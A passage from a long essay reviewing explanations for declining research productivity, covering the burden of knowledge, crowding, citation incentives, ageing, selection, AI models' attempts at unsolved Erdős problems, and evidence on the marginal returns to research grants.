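Horgan thinks fundamental physics is close to running out of major discoveries. In the Scientific American article *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, he argues that nearly all the prize-winning physics of recent decades either extended established theories or produced new technology. His one exception is the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which he regards as so far just an odd twist in big bang cosmology. He thinks physicists have already worked out so much of how reality operates that no great revolutions are left. He quotes Richard Feynman,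 who in 1967 compared finding the fundamental laws to discovering America, which can happen only once.

This is a much stronger claim than the low-hanging-fruit argument, which requires only that the next discovery take more work than the last. It is also hard to reconcile with the open questions in physics. Physicists can't say what dark matter is or how gravity fits with quantum mechanics, so there are fundamental facts left to find.

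Horgan's case is stronger if he means that physicists can't reach those facts. He cites Lawrence Krauss, who rejects the idea that science is ending but concedes that at extremes of scale, physicists may one day have to argue about what is plausible instead of testing it. In the short run, a finished subject and an unreachable one look the same to a funder. But an unreachable subject, unlike a finished one, could be revived by a cheap new way to accelerate particles.

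We can't tell from a long run of work within established theories whether easy discoveries are running out. Horgan says the famous story of Lord Kelvin declaring physics complete is apocryphal, but Arbesman cites historical work on a wider belief in the late nineteenth century that science was almost finished. Relativity and quantum mechanics arrived soon afterwards.

### The burden of knowledge

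Researchers must learn a growing amount before they reach the frontier of a field, which economists call the burden of knowledge. This is a separate mechanism from easy discoveries running out, and it could reduce research productivity even if the problems at the frontier were no harder than before.

Benjamin Jones, an economist (not the Charles Jones of the production function), worked out the theory in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Inventors who face more prior knowledge can study for longer or learn a narrower subject. Those who specialize need collaborators who know the rest. Jones tested this on American patents and found that, over time, inventors were older at their first patent, less likely to switch between technologies and more likely to work in large teams.

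He also compared fields and found that teams were larger and inventors more specialised where patents rested on more prior knowledge, but age at first invention varied little. His theory predicts this combination, because people entering a field with more prior knowledge can choose a narrower part of it instead of training for longer.

A later start can't explain much of the decline on its own. If researchers work until 65 and begin original work at 30 instead of 25, they lose five of their forty productive years, or an eighth. Specialisation could matter more. If a discovery that once took one person now takes four, each spending as long on it as the one person did, output per person falls to a quarter. Combined with the later start, it falls to about 22% of its old level. But a team of four may make a larger discovery than one person could, and then these figures overstate the loss.

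However, new knowledge can also replace old knowledge. Medieval astronomers had to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles to predict where a planet would be. Kepler and Newton made nearly all of that unnecessary, and a student can now learn in a few weeks why planets follow ellipses. Researchers can also use knowledge they never acquire, as when a biologist works with an electron microscope without being able to build one.

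Clancy replies that new knowledge usually displaces only part of the old. As long as some of the old remains necessary, the total a researcher needs to know will keep growing, though he allows that there are probably exceptions. Physics fits this pattern, since students still learn Newton's mechanics before relativity, which corrected it.

One possible exception is the arrival of quantum mechanics. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg, whom Alexander quotes, found that the image of the brilliant young physicist was accurate in the 1920s and 1930s. Physicists who have done Nobel-winning work since 1980 were 48 on average when they did it. Quantum mechanics seems to have lightened the burden by making much of what older physicists knew less useful. The objection is therefore right that the burden can fall, but in physics it later grew back.

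### Can research make new easy problems?

In Alexander's model, the new cave is found by luck. *Science is mining not foraging*, an essay written in reply, treats such openings as a normal product of research. It compares science to miners digging outwards from a small cave. Removing rock exposes more rock, some of it soft, and each tunnel gives later miners a quick route to places that first took years to reach.

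How much new rock miners expose depends on the shape of the space. If they dig along a line, they always face the same amount of rock. If they dig outwards on a flat plane, clearing four times the area doubles the length of the edge, so twice as many people can work without getting in each other's way. With more dimensions, the exposed surface grows faster. The essay suggests that the space of ideas has many dimensions, but describes this as an intuition that can't be proved.

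Under the mining model, old questions that remain unsolved are almost certainly hard, because researchers would already have answered the easy ones. Someone who judges a science by its famous unsolved questions will therefore think it is stuck, even if researchers are advancing quickly on questions that nobody could have asked fifty years ago.

A supply of new problems doesn't necessarily restore the original success rate, though. In the example of the 50 easy and 50 hard problems, suppose that equal numbers of new easy and hard problems arrive every year. Researchers solve the easy ones soon after they appear, while the hard ones accumulate. The success rate eventually settles at about 9%, down from 27.5% at the start.

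In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) looked for renewal in economics. They used software to sort the abstracts of more than 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. They measured each topic's importance in a given year by the share of new articles that dealt with it. For 62 topics, this share rose to a single peak and then fell. It was still rising for eight topics and fell throughout for five. For the other 15, it declined and then recovered.

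Aghion and colleagues found that new combinations of topics kept appearing at a steady rate. They counted a combination if the two topics continued to appear together as the leading topics of articles for at least ten years. They also found no fall in citations, or in the variety of work that papers drew on, as topics aged. They conclude that ideas become harder to find within each topic but not in economics as a whole.

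Neither half of that conclusion follows easily from the evidence. A topic's share of articles can fall just because other topics are growing, and the number of articles on a typical topic kept rising after its share peaked. This looks more like a shift in researchers' interests than a subject running out of discoveries.

The optimistic half depends on total output. The number of publishing authors grew by 4.7% a year, which multiplies it about 25 times over 70 years. If the flow of new combinations stayed constant, the number per author fell to about a twenty-fifth of its starting level. Some of the growth in authors comes from better records. Also, 90 fixed topics allow only 4,005 possible pairs, so the count of new combinations could hardly have kept pace with the number of authors. Still, Rescher's pattern of steady discovery from a growing workforce appears here too. Aghion and colleagues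 have good evidence that economists keep finding new subjects, but not that each economist finds as many as before.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of whether easy discoveries are running out, because an unsolved problem stays the same for decades and working on it doesn't require larger equipment, such as particle accelerators. In 2026, AI systems also became a new way to work on problems that human mathematicians had left unsolved.

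Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician (not the Bloom of "Bloom and colleagues" in earlier sections), catalogues them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting for a test that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, runs on AI systems. To solve one, a system has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

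In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
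| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. By contrast, Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that finding its ten results of August 2026 would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That figure covers only those ten problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes some of them as only partly resolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody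 can calculate a success rate.

Two months later, many more of the problems had been solved. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them in those manuscripts.

Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which leave little doubt about the reasoning as long as the Lean statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians have to check the others. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). A correct proof may also contain few new ideas, and experts take longer to judge its originality.

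### Were the problems hard, or just expensive for people?

Some long-unsolved problems are easy ones that nobody had bothered to try. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved before this test were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Mathematicians had forgotten these problems until Bloom's website made them popular. Quanta Magazine describes one that Erdős posed in 1981. A mathematician called van Doorn left the first comment on its page in October 2025, and by early November he had made progress on it without AI.

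Neglect doesn't explain the famous cases. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Mathematicians had written numerous papers about it. The AI's written proof was only 18 pages long, so the solution was short enough for a person to read, but people had failed to find it for decades. (Turning it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Failures in Epoch AI's test may therefore sometimes be failures to write Lean.)

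This suggests that part of a problem's difficulty depends on who is searching. In Alexander's terms, AI is an unusually tall forager who can reach fruit that people had walked past near the camp. The $44,000 per solution is less than most university mathematicians in America earn in a year, and people had spent far more than a year on many of these problems.

But the problems weren't equally difficult for Astra either. It solved two of them every time it tried, for a few hundred dollars at most, but never solved the great majority. A later model solved more, and the problems it left unsolved will probably be harder on average than those it solved. A new kind of researcher seems to go through its own sequence from easy problems to hard ones, starting at a different point from the old kind.

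It is unclear how far this applies to physics. AI may find theories that physicists missed, but no amount of reasoning can replace an experiment that needs a larger accelerator. Even in mathematics, the number of mathematicians will soon be a poor measure of research input. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

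### What does the explanation predict that others don't?

If easy discoveries are running out, returns should depend on how much work people have already done on a subject, not on the date. If modern funding or university careers are to blame, returns should fall in both old and new subjects at the same universities. Disruption scores have risen for artificial intelligence and fetal surgery while falling in general, which fits the first explanation better, though the scores may not be a reliable measure.

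If easy discoveries are running out, the decline should also have begun long before modern universities. Alexander points out that the ancient Greek world had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the West has now. Yet the Greeks measured the Earth, predicted eclipses and founded geometry, and modern scientists probably don't make a thousand times as many discoveries of that importance. Bad grant rules can't explain a decline that old. The comparison is very rough, though, and bad rules may still have made the decline steeper since 1950.

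The burden of knowledge predicts longer training and narrower careers, which depletion alone does not. It also predicts that clearer textbooks and better theories would help. If depletion is the problem, they would do little, because a physicist who already knows the subject would still have only hard problems left.

Crowding is harder to separate from depletion because new subjects usually have both few researchers and many easy problems. Studying a subject that has lost most of its researchers would distinguish the two, since their departure relieves crowding but doesn't bring back the easy problems.

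AI models could also be used to test this, because a model's ability and working conditions can be held fixed across old and new problems. Researchers could give one model a random sample of unsolved problems from a single branch of mathematics, some posed recently and some that many people had already attempted. If earlier work removes the easy problems, the model should succeed less often on those that people had tried hardest to solve, given the same amount of computation for each problem.

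## Could crowding, incentives or ageing explain the decline instead?

Researchers could also achieve less on average for reasons unrelated to how hard the remaining problems are. Their fields may have become so crowded that good ideas go unnoticed, or universities and funders may reward safe work over new ideas. The scientific workforce has grown older in several countries. As science expanded, it may also have taken in people who are less good at research. Funders can address at least some of these causes, but they can't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

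### Too many papers

The simplest kind of crowding is duplication, which lowers λ, the crowding exponent. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, propose a different kind, in which so many new papers appear that old ideas stay dominant. Researchers who can't keep up with the literature judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors tie their work to those and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete with one another for attention. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time, one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

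They tested this on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across Web of Science's 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

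The list of top papers also changes less in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000 (1 would mean an identical order). As a field grows, a new paper becomes less likely ever to enter its top 0.1%. Papers that do typically take nine years in a small field but less than a year in the largest ones. Chu and Evans infer that papers in large fields no longer rise by gradually winning readers.

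Some of this would happen even if nobody changed how they read. If two papers in a small field would on average attract 10 and 12 citations a year, chance will put the weaker one ahead in about three years out of ten. In a field a hundred times larger, they would attract about 1,000 and 1,200, and chance would almost never reverse their order. For the same reason, fewer papers would reach the top 0.1% through one lucky year. The growing share of citations to top papers is harder to explain by chance, because random variation makes citations look more unequal in small fields than in large ones.

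Old fields also tend to be large, so what looks like an effect of size could be an effect of age. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared the same subjects over time and controlled for calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would raise it by 0.18, compared with an unadjusted difference of 0.49. Size seems to matter, but it accounts for less than half of the difference between small and large fields.

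A field can also progress while its most-cited article stays the same. In molecular biology, a 1976 article on a way to measure small amounts of protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, because biologists still use the method. Chu and Evans admit that one could hardly call the field stagnant over that time.

### Catching up with colleagues

Crowding could slow progress even if researchers judged every new idea fairly. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a community in which each researcher has a numbered level of knowledge. Researchers act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When they act, they either raise their own level by one or copy the level of a colleague who is further ahead.

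In one version, everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers at the front work on the next advance, and everyone else catches up. Just after an advance, only one researcher is at the front. Each action by someone else brings that person to the front, until someone already there acts and makes the next advance. An advance takes about 12.5 actions on average with 100 researchers and about 125 with 10,000.

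The community of 10,000 performs actions a hundred times as fast as the community of 100 but needs ten times as many for each advance, so it progresses only ten times as fast. The rate of progress therefore rises with the square root of the number of researchers, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. About 8% of actions produce something new in the smaller community, compared with 0.8% in the larger one, and researchers spend the rest catching up.

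Returns fall even faster when nobody knows who is ahead and researchers copy a colleague at random. If they spend half their time on new work, two researchers advance by about 0.72 levels per unit of time, and the rate cannot exceed 1.36 however many researchers there are. As the community grows, researchers do best to spend a larger share of their time learning from others.

In Nunn and colleagues' model, output per researcher falls even though ideas never become harder to find. But they didn't fit the model to data, and the result depends on everyone advancing along a single line. In the model, 1,000 researchers split among ten separate subjects make about 80 advances per unit of time in total, compared with 25 if they all work on one. Nunn and colleagues think knowledge branches more like a tree, so fields that divide into specialities as they grow may avoid much of this kind of crowding.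 On the other hand, the model probably makes catching up too easy, since a researcher can copy any amount of knowledge in a single action.

### Rewards for safe work

Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame the decline on the growing use of citations since the 1970s to judge scientists, and reject the idea that good discoveries are running out. In their account, an idea begins with a long period of exploration, when few people work on it and few cite the results. If it succeeds, a breakthrough follows, and then many researchers fill in the details and cite one another. A scientist who needs citations does better to join them than to explore something new. When fewer people explore, fewer ideas are ready for a breakthrough later.

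One of their examples starts in 1967, when biologists isolated a bacterium that thrives in a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. In 1976, other scientists isolated the enzyme it uses to copy DNA. Neither result attracted much attention. But the enzyme survives heating, which allowed scientists in the 1980s to automate the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that laboratories now routinely use when they analyse it.

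CRISPR, Bhattacharya and Packalen's other main example, fits their theory less well. Scientists first noticed these DNA sequences in 1987 and studied them in relative obscurity for two decades. By Bhattacharya and Packalen's own account, citations already dominated careers by then. Scientists evidently still did exploratory work, though they may have done less of it.

The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* calls the theory interesting but asks for more empirical tests. Bhattacharya and Packalen offer some data on 191,354 biomedical papers from 2001, sorted by how recently the ideas in the text had first appeared. Papers with newer ideas tended to be cited more, which seems to contradict the claim that citations discourage novelty. But the data include only published papers, and a scientist who tries something new may end up with nothing to publish.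 Bhattacharya and Packalen cite a study by Foster and colleagues, who found that innovative papers are more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to compensate for that risk.

Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, tested the theory more directly on 857,025 papers about human genes. To measure each gene's importance independently of how much scientists had already studied it, they counted the diseases linked to it in genome-wide scans, which compare the DNA of many people without assuming in advance which genes matter. After allowing for this measure, the journal and the lead scientist, they found that papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year, which is about 7% of the average paper's 2.85.

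They also found that researchers who worry less about their careers crowd less into popular topics. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, worked on less-studied genes than others did. The incentives theory predicts this pattern, which a shortage of good problems can't easily explain.

Genes with a close counterpart in mice are easier to study, and Lowery and colleagues used this to estimate how crowding itself affects citations. They estimated a penalty of 7 to 11 citations for working on an understudied gene. If that is also an annual figure, it is more than twice what the average paper receives, which isn't believable. Experiments on mice may attract citations for other reasons, such as giving clearer results, so the simple comparison is more credible.

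*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* also concludes that scientists neglect promising genes they could study with existing technology. Some accessible discoveries in genetics therefore remain to be made. Possible reasons for the neglect include the career prospects of junior researchers and the availability of grant support.

Peer reviewers may discourage new ideas too. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites a field experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which grant evaluators rated the most novel proposals lower. There is some evidence that different funding rules help. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite work by Azoulay and colleagues on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure better than the NIH does. Its funding led to more novel work and 97% more breakthrough papers. The institute tries to pick exceptional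 scientists, though, so the result depends on comparing them with equally promising scientists elsewhere.

These studies make it likely that incentives steer scientists towards crowded topics, but they don't show that incentives caused the long decline in research productivity. The decline began before the use of citations in evaluation took off in the 1970s, as physicists rated discoveries from the 1940s and 1950s below those of the golden age. Research productivity has also fallen in seed breeding and chip making, where companies have little reason to care about citations.

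Other institutional problems could add to the effect. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) reports that, according to some studies, grant applications take up nearly half of scientists' time. If scientists once spent no time on them, and nothing else changed, this would nearly halve output per scientist. Some of the estimates suggest a much larger fall, to a tenth of the earlier level or lower.

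### An older workforce

The idea that science advances "one funeral at a time" dates to 1950, according to Pittwire (2026). The phrase usually refers to the physicist Max Planck's view that new theories win when their opponents die. Works in Progress describes some evidence for this in the life sciences. When an eminent scientist dies unexpectedly, their collaborators publish less, while newcomers enter the field and produce an unusually large share of its influential work.

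Ageing might also explain the falling share of citations to recent work. Clancy reports that Cui, Wu and Evans found the share fell in nearly every field up to 2014. They suggest that older scientists know the older literature better and may also insist on citations to it when they review other people's papers.

The same researchers, with Yiling Lin, published a larger study in *Science* in May 2026. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, they followed 12.5 million scholars who published at least three works between 1960 and 2020, and counted each scientist's age from the first publication. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel, meaning that they drew on work nobody had previously connected, but less disruptive as measured by the CD index. The average age of the works a scientist cited rose by about a month with each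 year of their career, which the team calls the nostalgia effect.

At a month a year, a scientist's references become three years and four months older over a 40-year career. If the average scientist in a field became ten years older, this effect alone would make the average reference only ten months older. Steimer reports that the effect is stronger for teams and whole fields, because younger colleagues are pressured to adopt older ideas. But Chu and Evans found that scientists of any generation cite famous papers more when their field grows. In electrical engineering, the field's current size mattered at least 16 times as much as its size when the author entered it. Some of this apparent nostalgia could therefore be a response to crowding.

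Earlier studies of citing habits don't fully agree. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors cite steadily older literature from the age of 41. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior authors cite more of the old foundational works but generally keep up with recent work as well as their junior colleagues do. It also found that productive scientists with many collaborators cite more recent work, whatever their age.

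The use of the CD index is a further weakness. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects it altogether as a measure of innovation, and the index also has a specific problem in studies of age. If a senior scientist cites a famous old paper, many later papers will cite the famous paper but not the scientist's own, which pulls a positive score towards zero even if the new idea is just as original.

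Even if the findings are right, ageing is probably too weak to explain much of the decline. If older scientists made half as many important discoveries as younger ones, and their share of the workforce rose from 20% to 50%, average output would fall from 90% of a young scientist's output to 75%, a drop of a sixth. Ageing also fits the timing poorly, because the physics scores were already falling in the decades after the Second World War, when science was growing fast. A field that doubles in size every 15 years always has at least half its members in their first 15 years, and American universities could make professors retire at 70 until 1994.

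### More researchers, a lower average

A field that grows may have to recruit less able or less committed people. Suppose its 100 best researchers each make one important discovery per decade, and it then hires 900 more who each make a tenth as many. Total discoveries per decade rise from 100 to 190, but the average per researcher falls from 1 to 0.19, even though the original researchers are as good as before and their problems are no harder.

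This selection effect somewhat resembles Price's square-root rule. As Nunn and colleagues state it, half of a community's output comes from a number of people equal to the square root of the community's size. Universities have expanded enough for selection to matter. According to Works in Progress, American universities had 80,000 instructional staff in the 1930s and have more than 1.5 million today.

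Selection fits the Nobel survey in chemistry and medicine better than it fits physics. Clancy's argument that the best discovery from a larger pool should be better depends on newcomers being as likely as anyone else to make great discoveries. If they rarely do, the best discoveries will stay about as good as before, which is roughly what chemists and medical researchers said about the second half of the century. But physicists said the best discoveries had become less important, and selection doesn't explain that, because adding weaker colleagues doesn't by itself make the best physicists worse.

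Crowding could explain the decline indirectly. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans, argues that new theories struggle in large fields full of mediocre researchers, where careers depend more on social dynamics than on insight. The post makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check, such as CRISPR and deep learning (the method behind modern AI). Works in Progress also suggests that fewer geniuses now do research, as the most talented people may have left science for other careers.

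Expansion needn't lower average ability, however. Women and people from poor families or poor countries had little chance of becoming physicists in 1920, which kept many of the most able people out of the field. Opening it to them could have raised average ability even as the field grew. Nobody seems to have measured which effect was larger in physics.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes can operate together, and their effects multiply. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and λ is 0.5, output per researcher falls to 32% of its old level. Halve that for grant applications and take off a sixth for ageing, and it falls to about 13%, without any problem becoming harder. These are deliberately generous assumptions, but they show that even a steep fall in research productivity needn't mean that easy discoveries have run out. (If λ comes from counting heads, it already includes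 any loss from weaker recruits, so selection shouldn't count again.)

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen to output per researcher if conditions changed.

| Explanation | In a new field | If a mature field shrinks | If institutions reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted easy problems | High at first, then falls as work accumulates | Stays low | Changes little |
| Crowding | High while the field is small | Recovers | Improves if researchers spread out |
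| Incentives | Low if the same rewards apply | Changes little | Recovers after a delay |
| Ageing | High if mostly young people join | Falls further if hiring stops | Improves if young scientists gain independence |
| Selection | High if the ablest people join first | Rises if the weakest leave | Changes little unless hiring changes |

Researchers have partly tested the predictions for new fields. Disruption scores have risen in artificial intelligence and fetal surgery, which is hard to explain by incentives because scientists in those fields also need citations. The rise is consistent with the other four explanations.

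Chu and Evans compared large fields with small ones, which doesn't test what happens when a mature field shrinks. If output per researcher recovered in a shrinking field without a change in who was doing the research, crowding would be the more likely cause of the decline.

The Howard Hughes grants are the best test of reform so far, and their results support the incentives explanation. The end of compulsory retirement in 1994 provides a test of ageing, because it made American faculties older without making their problems harder. Steimer reports that Cui and colleagues analysed this change, but doesn't estimate how much disruption fell as a result. Selection is the least tested of the five explanations. One could test it by comparing scientists hired when a field was expanding quickly with those hired into the same field a few years earlier or later, once both groups have had time to build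 a career.

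## How much does one more academic researcher or grant add now?

A funder can't tell from a century-long fall in output per researcher how much the next researcher would add, because harder problems and crowding would leave the same historical record. A new researcher would add about as much as the average colleague if the fall came entirely from harder problems, but less, and perhaps nothing, if it came from crowding.

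Economists therefore try to measure the marginal return directly. To do this, they need cases in which some researchers or fields got extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Comparing researchers who have grants with those who don't would be misleading, because funders choose people who would probably have published more anyway.

### Just above and just below the line

The NIH scores grant applications and funds the best until the money runs out. Applicants just below the cutoff are nearly as good as those just above it, so a later difference in their output should come from the grant. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied the papers and citations of people who applied for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years,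 a 7% increase on the about 14 papers applicants would have published without it.

This doesn't mean that science gets one paper for every $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that funders compete for good researchers, so an applicant whom the NIH rejects can often find money elsewhere. If a rejected applicant raises $1.4 million from other sources, a winner has only $300,000 more to spend, and that is the cost of the extra paper. The NIH grant also leaves $1.4 million of other funders' money for other researchers, whose papers the comparison doesn't count. The study is therefore good evidence of a grant's effect on its winner, but much weaker evidence of its effect on science.

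Counting papers also misses what happens to a laboratory's staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looked at laboratories with a single NIH grant of this kind. When the funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase.

Grants near the funding cutoff might also be worse than the average grant. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that among applications scored in the top 20%, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. But a score that barely predicts one grant's output can still predict differences in average output. On the study's fitted line, a grant at the 20th percentile produces about 1.3 fewer papers than one at the 10th, which isn't trivial when the median grant produces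 six.

### From grants to patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured what whole research areas gain from extra money. At the NIH, a committee for each scientific subject ranks the applications. An institute for each group of diseases then funds them in order, using the rankings from many committees. Near the cut-off, luck largely determines which subjects get slightly more money. Suppose the cancer institute has four applications on cell signalling close to its cut-off and would fund two on average. If it funds three, research on cell signalling in cancer gets a windfall of one grant, or about $1.6 million.

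An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents held by private companies, or one for every two or three grants. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five. More than half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study of the intended disease alone would have missed most of the benefit.

A rough comparison using the same data suggests that an extra dollar brings less than the average dollar, but not drastically less. On average, a research area received about $41 million in a year, and companies later took out the equivalent of 12.8 patents citing the work that money paid for. That is about 3.2 patents for every $10 million, while an extra $10 million of windfall money led to about 2.3, or 72% of the average. This estimate is imprecise too, but Azoulay and colleagues got similar ratios, between 71% and 82%,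 when they used all changes in funding, not just the windfalls. If money buys researchers at a constant price, these ratios correspond to a crowding exponent, λ, of 0.7 to 0.8.

Converting the patents into money takes much more guesswork. If each drug's sales are divided equally among its patents, of which there are about eight, each dollar of NIH funding leads to about $2.34 in drug sales. If every patent were essential to its drug, the figure would be nearly $19. A drug's value to patients could also be several times its sales or, for some expensive treatments, less than its sales. Azoulay and colleagues decline to state a rate of return because it would suggest more confidence than they have.

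### Larger grants or more grants?

A funder with more money can enlarge existing grants or support more people, and the returns may differ. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared 374 Canadian university researchers who had grants of different sizes from the same national council. They assumed that output rises with funding raised to a power b. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles output. If b is 0.4, doubling it raises output by only 32%. They estimated b for four measures of output, all based on papers or citations:

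| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Most of the values are below 1, so researchers with larger grants generally produced less per dollar. But for total citations, chance could explain why each of the three values differs from 1. The evidence for diminishing returns is clearest for highly cited papers. Fortin and Currie calculate that two researchers with half the money each would produce 20% more of these than one researcher with all of it.

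The comparison doesn't show the causal effect of larger grants. Councils tend to give larger grants to stronger researchers, which makes b look too high, and to more expensive projects, which makes it look too low. Fortin and Currie partly avoided these biases by following the same people over time, and found that researchers whose grants grew didn't publish more as a result. The most productive researchers in one period were usually the most productive in the next, whatever happened to their funding.

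These grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities already paid the professors' salaries. This is partly why spreading such grants widely looks like good value. A funder who wants to add a new professor also has to pay for the salary and the laboratory, so output per grant dollar would overstate the return.

### How productive do researchers think they are?

All of these studies count outputs such as papers and patents, which are poor units of knowledge. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) instead ask researchers what they would give up for more resources. A professor who would accept a $20,000 salary cut for a given amount of research money presumably expects to achieve more with it than a colleague who would give up only $2,000.

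In a survey, 4,003 American professors in all major fields, including the humanities, considered hypothetical changes to their jobs over five years. In some, the university would guarantee an extra $250,000 or $1 million of research funding, or remove all administrative duties, in return for a lower salary. In another, it would add 20 hours of duties a month for a higher salary. The professors stated the lowest salary at which they would accept each offer. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

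A professor might also value funding highly because she hates writing grant applications or cares little about money. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore fit a model in which professors care about their salary, their research output and their free time, and divide their working hours accordingly. Output in the model is:

output = productivity × funding^γ × research time^(1−γ)

The exponent γ measures how much a person's research depends on money, and it tends to be high in chemistry and low in the social sciences. The surveyed professors also reported their salaries, funding and working hours. Researchers can use these answers in the model to calculate how productive each professor must expect to be for the stated trade-offs to make sense, without needing a price for funding or a count of results.

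Within a broad field, a professor at the 90th percentile is expected to be about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Controlling for narrower fields and personal characteristics reduces the ratio to 29. For comparison, the ratio between manufacturing firms in the same industry is typically between 1.5 and 5.

If productivity follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and the ratio is 29, the median professor is about 42% as productive as the average one, because a few people at the top pull the average up. Adding an ordinary researcher would then give a funder less than half the average output, even without crowding, while adding an exceptional one would give many times the average.

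Bertolotti and colleagues then calculate that total output would rise by about 160% if someone who knew everyone's productivity redistributed the existing research money and administrative duties within each broad field. Almost all of the gain would come from redistributing the money. The ideal budgets vary somewhat less than the real ones, so most of the gain comes from giving the large grants to different people, not from making them larger. This fits Fortin and Currie's finding that large grants don't reliably go to those who would use them best.

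According to the model, getting the same 160% gain in output without redistribution would take about 40% more total funding. The gain is so large partly because the calculation increases every professor's guaranteed funding in proportion to what they already have. Half of the professors have $5,000 a year or less, so most of the new money goes to a minority, and more productive researchers tend to have more funding. Guaranteed money also lets researchers spend less time on fundraising and about 25% more time on research. A general increase in research budgets might achieve much less.

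The estimated gains from redistribution are probably too high as well. Professors said what they would do in hypothetical situations, and some may overrate themselves. Only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey, although they had similar grants and publications to those who didn't. The model can't separate a researcher's talent from the advantages of an established laboratory, which might disappear if the money moved elsewhere. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as upper bounds.

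A real funder would also have to find the productive researchers. Women and people with fewer publications and grants tend to get less than they should according to the model, but these traits explain little of the overall mismatch. Professors may know how productive they are, but they would have good reason to exaggerate if grants depended on their answers.

### High returns with falling productivity

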